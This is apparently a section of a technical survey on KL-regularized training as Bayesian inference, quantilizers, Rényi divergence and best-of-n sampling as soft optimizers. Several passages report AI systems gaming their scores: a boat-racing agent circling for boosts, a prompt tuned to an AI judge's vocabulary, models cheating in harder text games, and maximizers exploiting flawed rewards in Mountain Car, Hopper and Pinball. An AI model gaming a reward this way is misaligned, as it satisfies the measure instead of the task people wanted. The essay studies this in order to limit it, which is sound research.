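A doctor could use this calculation to weigh three possible diagnoses after a positive test, if the diagnoses make that result 20%, 50% and 80% likely. The third diagnosis goes from least to most probable. A biologist could use it for three strains of bacteria with the same percentages as their survival rates under an antibiotic. The third strain goes from rarest to most common. The sum of the products, 0.41, is the doctor's overall probability of a positive test and the biologist's overall survival rate.

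If every surviving bacterium then divides three times, the fitness values become 1.6, 4 and 6.4. The new shares stay the same, but a likelihood cannot be 6.4.

The formula applies whenever amounts grow by different factors and are expressed as shares of the total, as with companies' market shares. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that many systems have this form without being instances of Bayesian inference. A modeller can also choose to have the weights represent beliefs. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), they represent a game player's beliefs, and the replicator equation performs the Bayesian update.

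### KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference

KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a base policy π₀, where a high τ favours imitation and a low τ favours maximization. Let x be one complete answer from a language model and r(x) its reward. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x)e^(r(x)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σπ₀(x)e^(r(x)/τ)

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

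E_π[r] − τD(π‖π₀) = τ ln Z − τD(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for sequences of actions, in which each action's long-run value replaces its reward.

The optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and e^(r/τ) as the likelihood. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are −1.61, −0.69 and −0.22. At τ = 1, the values of e^(r/τ) are about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The optimal policy multiplies the original probabilities by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39.

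Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for the claim in their title, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by first considering training without the penalty. A model that only maximizes reward ends up giving the highest-scoring answer every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety. With the penalty, training becomes variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence.

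Korbak and colleagues add that reinforcement learning alone makes a model's output degenerate, while divergence minimization works well without it. They cite generative distributional control, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

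This is good evidence that the target distribution matters. It doesn't show that the target is more than formally a posterior, since one can train a model towards any distribution.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. An engineer who dislikes a model's answers can then ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it. The same target can guide methods that don't change the model's weights, the simplest of which is to discard unacceptable answers and generate new ones.

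### What would make exp(reward/τ) a likelihood?

The Bayesian reading is literally true for a filter that rejects answers containing curse words. The likelihood is 1 for a clean answer and 0 for any other, so the answers that pass have exactly the base model's distribution conditional on being clean. The reading requires further assumptions when the reward is numerical.

Interpreting a reward as a likelihood requires an event, because a likelihood is the probability of something. The usual approach, known as control as inference, introduces a binary variable O and sets P(O = 1|x) = e^(r(x)/τ). In Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), O = 1 means that a text is not offensive.

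If e^(r/τ) is the probability that an answer is acceptable (O = 1), no reward r can exceed 0, because probabilities can't exceed 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) assumes that rewards meet this condition, while *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) subtracts a constant from them to ensure it. Subtracting a constant multiplies every e^(r/τ) by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the normalizing constant Z. For the same reason, *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) treats values above 1 as harmless for the inference itself. But this also means that we can't infer the probability of O = 1 from the optimal policy. At τ = 1, subtracting ln 2 from every reward halves each answer's assumed probability of being acceptable and leaves the policy unchanged.

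The event therefore needs a definition that someone could check. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) calls an answer good if a person would prefer it to a fixed reference answer. Reward models often rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of that preference is

σ(r(x) − r(reference)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If engineers replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability that people prefer an answer to the reference, KL-regularized training at τ = 1 targets the true posterior given that the answer is good. *BRAIn* (2024) also trains towards a posterior of this kind. The replacement can change the policy a great deal. If two answers score 3 and 6 points above the reference, people prefer them to it 95.3% and 99.8% of the time. Conditioning on an answer being good therefore favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of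 only 1.05, while using e^r as the likelihood favours it by a factor of 20.

The temperature also needs an interpretation. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises every likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each approved the answer. But an engineer chooses τ in training, whereas in statistics the data determine the number of observations. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on such choices.

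Finally, someone would have to observe the event, and in control as inference nobody does. The engineer assumes that O = 1 and calculates what follows, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the method as "computation, not statistical inference".

Some versions define O = 1 to mean that an action is optimal, but taking this too literally can cause errors. If an agent knows that one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.9, the probability that the second is optimal is zero. With equal priors and τ = 1, however, the exponential rule gives it a probability of 47.5%. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) concludes that treating exponentiated rewards this way can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors.

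### Fresnel's equations without the ether

The best-known structural recovery in physics concerns light. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel found equations for how much light reflects off the boundary between two transparent materials and how much passes through. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes light as waves in an electromagnetic field. Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's, although Maxwell's mature theory doesn't depend on an elastic solid.

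In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall defended structural realism using the case of Fresnel, whose equations for light were right even though he was wrong about the ether. *Structural Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) explains that Worrall wanted to reconcile two arguments. The first is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The second is that many successful theories turned out to be wrong about what exists, so ours may be wrong too. Worrall's answer was to believe in the structure that successful theories describe and to withhold belief about the nature of the things that have it.

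Worrall recognized that equations rarely survive a change of theory so completely. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism*, agrees that the case is atypical but not unique, since Sadi Carnot's principle of maximum efficiency outlasted the theory that heat is a fluid. More often, the old equations are only a limiting case of the new ones, as Newton's formula for kinetic energy is in relativity. Worrall thought limiting cases also support structural realism, because the correspondence principle applies only to the mathematics.

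The main objection to inferring more from shared structure comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it in 1928 against an earlier version of the view. Suppose all we know about some unseen objects is that there are five of them and that some relation arranges them in a line. Any five objects can be arranged in a line, for example by listing them, so we know only that there are five. To learn more, we have to know which relation is meant, and we can't get that from structure alone. Some structural realists reply that they mean only natural or causal relations, but that restriction goes beyond pure form.

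Stemeroff (2022) argues that continuity of form is necessary for realism but not sufficient, because the shared equations might just be a convenient language for observed facts. Fresnel's equations at least describe the same observations in both theories. They predict that glass with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4%, of the light that hits it head-on. Anyone with a lamp and a light meter can test this without deciding what light is made of. Doctors and biologists who use the formula in the table share no such measurement.

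### Separating form from content

One way to find out how much content came along with a shared equation is to check whether each assumption behind the old result translates into something true in the new setting. For natural selection, several do not:

- A likelihood depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, but fitness can depend on the rest of the population. A rare colour may protect a moth only while predators haven't learned to look for it. For this reason, Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation.
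- Bayes' rule never revives a hypothesis whose probability is zero, whereas mutation creates types that did not exist before. Iacovacci stresses that the analogy holds only for selection without mutation in infinite populations. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) extends the probabilistic reading to mutation, but this requires a prediction step, which forecasts how a hidden state will change, as well as a Bayesian update.
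- The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible observations must add up to 1. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) therefore writes a type's fitness in an environment as the probability of that environment given the type, times a factor that depends only on the environment. But then no type can be fitter than another in every possible environment, because its probabilities would add up to more. A strain of bacteria that does better both with and without the antibiotic does not fit.

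In KL-regularized training, the prior translates well because π₀(x) is the probability that the base model produces x, but the likelihood translates only with the additions described above.

Another check is whether theorems carry over. In Bayesian inference, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each is, always equals the prior. A positive test has a probability of 0.41 and changes the doctor's probabilities to 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39. A negative test has a probability of 0.59 and changes them to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. The weighted averages are the prior probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. So before the test, a doctor who trusts these numbers can't expect the result to make the third diagnosis more probable. But a biologist can expect the antibiotic to increase the third strain's share, and an engineer can expect training to make high-reward answers more common. The theorem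 fails in these two cases because they have no counterpart to the negative test.

When an agent acts in an uncertain environment, even the formula for the optimal policy stops matching Bayes' rule. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −3, and a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. The base policy picks each action half the time, and τ = 1. Conditioning on O = 1 gives the gamble a probability of 91%, because success is likely if the gamble pays off. The optimal KL-regularized policy gives it only 12%, because its average reward is −5. Control as inference recovers the KL-regularized policy only if it holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. Without this restriction, the agent's model of the environment tilts towards high-value outcomes, so the agent assumes it will be lucky. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* points this out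 for one common approximation. A language model that writes one answer for a fixed reward does not have this problem.

Theorems that depend only on multiplying and rescaling carry over. Harper proves one about stable mixtures, in which selection restores the balance between types after a small disturbance. Near such a mixture, the KL divergence from it to the current population falls with every generation. Harper argues that selection and inference are connected because both follow from the geometry of probability distributions. But this geometry doesn't require any biological assumptions or anyone who holds beliefs.

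The most demanding check is whether the recovery yields a number that could be wrong. Recovering only the form yields almost no such numbers, because any change from one set of positive weights to another is a Bayesian update for some choice of multipliers. Likewise, any policy q that gives positive probability to the same answers as π₀ is the optimal policy for the reward τ ln(q(x)/π₀(x)). A model trained to insult its users is therefore as Bayesian in form as a polite one. This is Newman's objection again, but here we can write down the arbitrary relation explicitly.

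Measuring the multipliers independently makes the predictions testable. If a biologist measures each strain's survival rate separately and then mixes the strains, the predicted share of 39% and overall survival rate of 41% could both be wrong. For a language model, we could measure how often people prefer each answer to the reference. If the rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, people should prefer the base model's answers to the reference 41% of the time overall. The exponential reward gives no such prediction, because adding an arbitrary constant to the reward can change Z to any positive value.

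Korbak and colleagues mention that expected reward, as measured during training from human feedback, grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their Bayesian account doesn't explain this pattern. If it did, that would be much better evidence for the account than the shared formula is.

### Carrying proofs from one field to another

Structural recovery can be useful even if the two subjects share only a mathematical form. A proof about an equation holds wherever its assumptions hold, whatever the symbols stand for. Researchers can reuse algorithms in the same way, for example by trying improved methods of approximate inference for training reinforcement learners.

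Shalizi's paper on Bayesian updating is a documented example. It covers the case where every hypothesis is wrong and the observations depend on one another in complicated ways. Shalizi found the results by treating hypotheses as competing types in a population, with fitness proportional to likelihood, and then proved them in ordinary statistical terms. Under the paper's assumptions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth grows most slowly per observation. The difference between two hypotheses' rates determines how fast one overtakes the other.

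Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the only two hypotheses are 60% and 50%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.022 and 0.082 nats per toss. After 50 tosses with 35 heads, the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis have grown by a factor of about 21. Now imagine a plant that leaves 0.6 descendants on average in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, and a competitor that leaves 0.5 in either. After 50 years, 35 of them wet, the ratio of the first plant to the second has also grown by a factor of about 21. (Both populations have nearly vanished by then, which the shares don't reveal.)

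Shalizi also states that all but one of the main theorems would still hold if another loss replaced the negative log-likelihood, provided that the average loss per observation converges. The exception is the theorem that limits how far a Bayesian's predictions can remain from the truth. Its proof uses an inequality between KL divergence and another measure of distance, so it depends on the loss being a log-likelihood.

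## Do soft optimizers recover both imitation and maximization?

KL-regularized training recovers both imitation and maximization, in addition to the form of Bayes' rule. Its optimal policy copies the base policy when the temperature τ is very high and maximizes the reward when τ is very low. Quantilizers range between the same two extremes. Both are soft optimizers, meaning agents that pursue a score without fully maximizing it.

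An agent that imitates people is about as safe as they are but no more capable, while an agent that maximizes a score also exploits the mistakes in it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that an automated change to a prompt in a working product raised the pass rate assigned by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the system more precise at finding defects. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on text games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it.

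Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New paper*, which gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. People who trade shares rarely cause crashes, so an agent that stays close to what people do might avoid them too, even though its score doesn't account for crashes.

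### Two ways to stay close to the base policy

Let π₀(a) be the base policy's probability of taking action a, and let r(a) be the action's score. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, ranked by score. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer behaves as the base policy does in the best-scoring tenth of cases.

This rule is the solution to a maximization problem. Suppose that no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

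π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action a

The q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under this cap. It gives the best action its full allowance, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The last action to receive any probability may get only part of its allowance.

The KL-regularized policy replaces the cap with a price of τ for each nat of KL divergence from π₀. Its form, as we saw, is the base policy reweighted by the exponentiated scores:

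π(a) = π₀(a)e^(r(a)/τ)/Z

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores and drops low-scoring actions entirely. The KL-regularized policy also uses the sizes of the scores, and it keeps some probability on every action the base policy might take.

### How each family reaches its endpoints

With finitely many actions, a quantilizer recovers both imitation and maximization exactly. At q = 1 it is the base policy, and once q is no larger than the base probability of the best action, it always takes that action. The KL-regularized policy recovers the base policy only in the limit as τ goes to infinity, and the maximizer only in the limit as τ goes to zero. At every finite τ above zero it differs from both (unless all the scores are equal), though a designer can make the difference from either one as small as they like by changing τ, without more data or time. In both families, "the maximizer"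 takes the best action among those the base policy might take, since an action with a base probability of zero stays at zero.

As q approaches 1, the quantilizer converges to the base policy at a rate that doesn't depend on the scores. The cap makes the base policy a mixture that gives the quantilizer weight q, so the quantilizer moves at most a fraction 1 − q of the total probability. At the small-q end, the quantilizer equals the maximizer exactly, so no convergence rate is needed.

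For the KL-regularized policy at high τ, expanding the exponential gives

π(a) ≈ π₀(a)(1 + (r(a) − r̄)/τ)

where r̄ is the base policy's average score. The change in each probability shrinks as 1/τ, and the KL divergence shrinks as Var(r)/(2τ²), where Var(r) is the variance of the scores under the base policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gain in expected score is exactly τ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. At high τ this is about Var(r)/τ, so doubling τ halves the gain and cuts the divergence to a quarter. These rates depend on the scores. If someone multiplies every score by 1,000, τ must also be 1,000 times as large to give the same policy.

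At low τ, let p be the base probability of the best action and Δ its lead over the runner-up. The chance of taking any other action is at most

((1 − p)/p) · e^(−Δ/τ)

This shrinks very quickly once τ is well below Δ, but Δ can be as small as we like, so no single rate covers all scores. If two actions tie for first place, the limit divides the probability between them in the base policy's proportions. (With infinitely many actions, there may be no best action to converge to.)

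The quantilizer's advantage at this end matters less for a language model. A 100-token answer in which each token has probability one half has a base probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A quantilizer certain to pick that answer is about as unattainable as a temperature of zero.

### Four actions

Suppose the base policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, and their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The rare fourth action could be a brilliant idea or an exploit. The base policy's expected score is 0.78.

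A 0.1-quantilizer gives the fourth action its full allowance, 0.01/0.1 = 0.10, and the third action the remaining 0.90. This has an expected score of 2.8. The KL-regularized policy has the same expected score when τ is about 2.83:

| | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | KL-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action (score 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second action (score 1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Third action (score 2) | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
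| Fourth action (score 10) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Expected score | 0.78 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| KL divergence from base, in nats | 0 | 1.63 | 0.49 |

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is more than three times that of the KL-regularized policy, yet the quantilizer takes the rare action half as often. KL divergence is an average over the new policy's actions, so the quantilizer's large changes to common behaviour increase it. The KL-regularized policy gets most of its score from the rare action, which people almost never take, and its other behaviour still resembles theirs.

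The families also respond differently to an error in the top score. If the fourth action's score is 20 instead of 10, the quantilizer's choices stay the same, because the ranking has not changed. With τ still at 2.83, the KL-regularized policy now takes the fourth action 90% of the time. Heavy-tailed errors, which enormously inflate the scores of a few actions, are therefore a particular concern for KL penalties.

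### Taylor's guarantee

Call the amount by which the score overstates an action's true value its hidden cost, c(a), and suppose it is never negative. Nobody knows which actions have hidden costs, but the base policy's expected hidden cost is tolerable because people already live with it. The cap then limits the quantilizer's expected cost:

Σπ(a)c(a) ≤ Σ(π₀(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × the base policy's expected cost

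A 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most 10 times as costly as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any policy that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base policy's. Any policy with this guarantee has to respect the cap, because if it took some action t times as often as the base policy does, all the hidden cost could lie in that action, and its expected cost would be t times as high. In the example, the KL-regularized policy makes the fourth action about 21 times as likely, so its expected cost can be about 21 times the base policy's, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer with the same score.

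Which policy is preferable depends on where the hidden cost is and on what the designer knows about it. If only the third action has a hidden cost, the quantilizer's cost is 4.7 times the base policy's, and the KL-regularized policy's is only 1.2 times. Wahi uses KL divergence to derive a different kind of guarantee. If the score's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving a policy away from the base adds at most M√(D/2) to its expected error, where D is the KL divergence. For M = 10, this bound is 4.9 for the KL-regularized policy and 9.0 for the quantilizer, while the exact worst cases are 2.4 and 8.0. A designer who knows only that errors are bounded should therefore prefer the KL-regularized policy here, and one who knows only that the base policy has a low cost should prefer the quantilizer.

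A factor of 10 may still be too much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is fairly safe even if no one knows which apple is bad. But it warns that lowering the quantile seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the four-action example, going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the score from 2.8 to 10 and makes the rare action certain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing gains little over sampling from the underlying model, because a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful.

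Taylor's paper also identifies situations in which quantilizers do badly. One is repeated decisions, because the possible increase in probability multiplies with each choice. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row as a 0.5-quantilizer could make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it is under the base policy. Another is a base policy whose ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility.

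Sources also differ on what a quantilizer would build. An agent content with any good-enough result might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to get one. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if its base policy treats handing decisions to a maximizer as bizarre. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer still has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. These points are compatible, because the base policy can make one known route to a maximizer unlikely without giving the agent a reason to keep its successors limited.

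### A family that contains both

Taylor, posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, described a larger family that includes both policies. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P(a)^α Q(a)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/Q(a) as α goes to infinity. An agent that maximizes its expected score minus a weight times D_α is therefore KL-regularized at α = 1 and a quantilizer at α = ∞.

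Orders between 1 and infinity give intermediate policies. Of all policies that score 2.8 in the four-action example, the one with the smallest divergence of order 2 takes the rare action with probability 0.14, compared with 0.21 for order 1 and 0.10 for infinite order. Its KL divergence from the base policy, 0.93 nats, also lies between those of the other two policies.

At infinite order, penalizing divergence can have very different results from capping it. Consider an agent that faces the same four actions, with a penalty that subtracts w times the logarithm of its largest ratio from its score. Its best choice is to copy the base policy if w is above 2.0, and to take the rare action every time if w is below 2.0. No value of w makes it a 0.1-quantilizer, because each further increase in the ratio adds less to the penalty than the last, while the gain from the rare action grows at a constant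 rate. A designer who wants the 0.1-quantilizer has to cap the ratio at 10 directly.

Orders below 1 lead towards pure maximization. As a commenter on Taylor's post noted, a divergence of order 0 depends only on which actions have positive probability. An agent can satisfy a limit on it by maximizing nearly all the time and copying the base policy the rest of the time.

Taylor also gives an objection in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. If the AI learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, its imitation will therefore almost never produce a correct solution. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer based on it succeeds once in ten thousand. A KL-regularized agent with a reward of 1 for a correct grid succeeds 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.05, but only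 by making correct grids about a million times as likely, and nothing ensures that it reaches them in a humanlike way.

The cap protects people only when the base policy already does something useful fairly often. If a task requires an action that the AI's model of people rarely produces, a strict cap makes the AI useless, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't hold without the cap.

### Best-of-n sampling

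Engineers often limit optimization by a simpler method. They draw n answers from the base model, score them all and keep the best. With finitely many answers and no tied scores, Wahi gives the exact probability of an answer as

Fⁿ − (F − π₀(a))ⁿ

where F is the base probability of drawing an answer that scores no higher than a.

Best-of-n recovers the base policy exactly at n = 1, but there is no setting between 1 and 2. It recovers maximization only asymptotically, as n grows, and each extra sample takes computing time. If the best answer has probability p under the base policy, the chance of missing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the rare action in the example, this chance is 37% after 100 samples and 0.7% after 500.

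Like a quantilizer, best-of-n limits how much more likely any answer can become. It can return an answer only if it drew that answer at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. This agrees with *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), whose bound on Rényi divergence approaches ln n as the order grows. Taylor's guarantee therefore holds for best-of-n with 1/q = n, and her optimality result implies that a quantilizer with the same cap scores at least as well. In the example, best-of-12 has an expected score of 2.84 and takes the rare action 11% of the time, while a 1/12-quantilizer scores 2.96.

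Other results place best-of-n close to the KL-regularized optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that any policy with nearly the optimal reward for its KL divergence must be close to the optimal policy, and uses this to connect the two methods. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, its proof assumes linear rewards and a simplified, memoryless language model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the resulting policy reaches the same score as the KL-regularized optimum with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

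In the four-action example, best-of-12 has a KL divergence of 1.37 nats from the base policy, whereas the KL-regularized policy reaches the same score with about 0.50 nats. The size of this gap depends on the scores, and it is large here because one rare action scores far higher than the rest. KL-regularized training uses that difference in scores, but best-of-n does not because it uses only the ranking.

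### When copying or maximizing is safer

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score can overstate an action's value but not understate it. Carey dropped this assumption. An action's true value is its score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. The idea is that a teacher may forget to write a requirement into the score but will usually respect it when demonstrating the task.

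If hidden benefits can't exceed some c, the q-quantilizer guarantees at least its expected score minus (k/q + (1 − q)c/q). With c = 0 this is Taylor's result, and Carey extends the optimality proof to positive c. The extra term, (1 − q)c/q, arises because the quantilizer may drop actions whose benefits made the demonstrations adequate. At q = 0.1 it is nine times c.

If hidden costs can't exceed c but hidden benefits can be of any size, the best guarantee always comes from either maximizing, which guarantees the top score minus c, or copying the base policy, which guarantees that policy's score minus k. If hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only copying has any guarantee. Every other policy takes at least one action more often than the base policy and another less often, so a hidden cost on the first and a matching benefit on the second can make it arbitrarily bad.

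The table applies these theorems to the four actions, with k = 0.1:

| What the score may leave out | Copy | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of any size, no benefits | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Costs up to 3 per action, benefits of any size | 0.68 | −0.2 | 7 |
| Costs up to 9.5 per action, benefits of any size | 0.68 | −6.7 | 0.5 |
| Costs and benefits of any size | 0.68 | none | none |

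The quantilizer does badly in the second row because it never takes the first two actions. If the first action had a large hidden benefit, the demonstrations would look adequate on average even if the third and fourth actions each had a hidden cost of 3. The quantilizer would incur that cost every time and never receive the benefit.

Even where quantilizing is the right approach, the theorems don't determine q. Under the assumptions of the first row, q = 0.2 guarantees 1.9, slightly better than 1.8. If the base policy's hidden cost were ten times as large, q = 1 would be best, because each step away from the base policy would lose more than it gained.

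### The early experiments

The first experiments used small games, such as a grid world in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Goal tiles were worth 0.9, while a corrupted tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard reinforcement learner got stuck on the corrupted tile. A quantilizing agent observed about as much reward but earned much more true reward, with larger variation between runs.

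Carey's 2019 experiments compared quantilizers with imitators and maximizers on three harder tasks, using recorded human play as the base policy:

- In Mountain Car, the true goal was to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- In Hopper, the true goal was to keep hopping forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over.
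- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped it there.

Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks. In Hopper, a 0.01-quantilizer also clearly outperformed the plain imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators.

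The results did not follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball met the assumptions of Taylor's guarantee, and it was not where quantilizing worked best. Carey notes that the agents learned from samples of the base policy and only approximated the quantilizer, so they could fall short of the guarantee. Carey also had only 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1% was about four games. A worst-case guarantee also does not predict which method will perform best on a particular task. The experiments are better evidence against maximizing these scores than for choosing quantilizing over copying.

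### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models mostly use best-of-n and its variants. Khalaf and colleagues generated answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and treated an established reward model as the true reward. They then trained much smaller reward models on preference labels from it, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. In some runs, the true reward rose with n, peaked and then fell while the score kept rising. In others, the true reward fell from the start as the score rose, so the best policy was the base model.

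Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. A designer can therefore look for a single best setting, but needs some measurements of the true reward to find it. A softened version of best-of-n samples from the n candidates with probabilities that rise with their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In a test where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, this version with a well-chosen temperature improved the true reward by about 10% from n = 50 onwards.

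Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems. They replaced best-of-n with a method that penalizes chi-squared divergence, which is e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Its accuracy did not fall as n grew, and they prove that it can't degrade beyond a certain point. They also prove that every method of this type, in its worst case, falls short of a good comparison policy by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers and C is e^(D₂) for the comparison policy. If ε is 0.05 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125, however much computing time the method uses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty during training instead of selection.

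In practice, training may not reach the KL-regularized optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence on two tasks, safety and summarization. Best-of-n came close to this limit, but two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it. A policy's shortfall on the regularized objective equals τ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. This follows from the identity behind the optimal policy, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) also proves. At τ = 0.05, a model 0.1 below the best possible value is still 2 nats from the optimal policy. Theorems about the endpoints of the optimal policy therefore apply only loosely to trained models.

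Researchers remain interested in older ideas of limited optimization. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests a method that maximizes one score while keeping others above acceptable thresholds, but leaves open whether it reduces over-optimization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, says the benefits of quantilizers are unlikely to outweigh their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, not only where the score is wrong.

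### Why the endpoints can't settle the choice

An even simpler agent also recovers both endpoints. It takes the highest-scoring action with probability v and otherwise copies the base policy. Setting v = 0 makes it an imitator, and setting v = 1 makes it a maximizer. To score 2.8 in the four-action example, it needs v = 0.22. It then takes the rare action 23% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.52 nats, almost the same figures as the KL-regularized policy. Being safe at v = 0 is not a good reason to propose this agent as a safety measure.

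Wahi compares the full paths from imitation to maximization in an example with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities range from 50% down to 0.5%. The base policy's true reward is 0.31. When the score overrates the two rarest outputs, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 for KL-regularized policies and 0.68 for best-of-n, then falls as optimization continues. The best quantilizer (q = 0.2) reaches 0.79, because the size of the inflated scores does not affect it. When the score instead overrates the most common output, KL-regularized policies and best-of-n both do worse than the base policy from the start, and no quantilizer beats the base policy by more than about 0.001.

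All these families copy the base policy at one end and maximize at the other, so the endpoints aren't a reason to choose one family over another. The choice depends on how large the score's errors are, which actions they affect and how often the base policy takes those actions. Some recent methods try to measure these factors. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one, Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and uses the estimate to decide how far to trust the highest scores.

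## Does a small step away from the recovery point change the result only a little?

Every soft optimizer in the previous section copies the base policy at one end of its range, but the purpose of training is to change the model. Engineers who count on imitation being safe want to move a short way from the base policy and remain nearly as safe. Recovering imitation at the endpoint reassures them only if a short move can't change the outcome much.

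### Continuity and slope

Let ε be the size of the step, and let G(ε) be the largest change in the outcome that any step of size ε or less can produce. A framework is continuous at its recovery point if G(ε) → 0 as ε → 0. The definition uses the largest change because a limit on step size allows every policy within that limit, and training searches for the one that scores highest.

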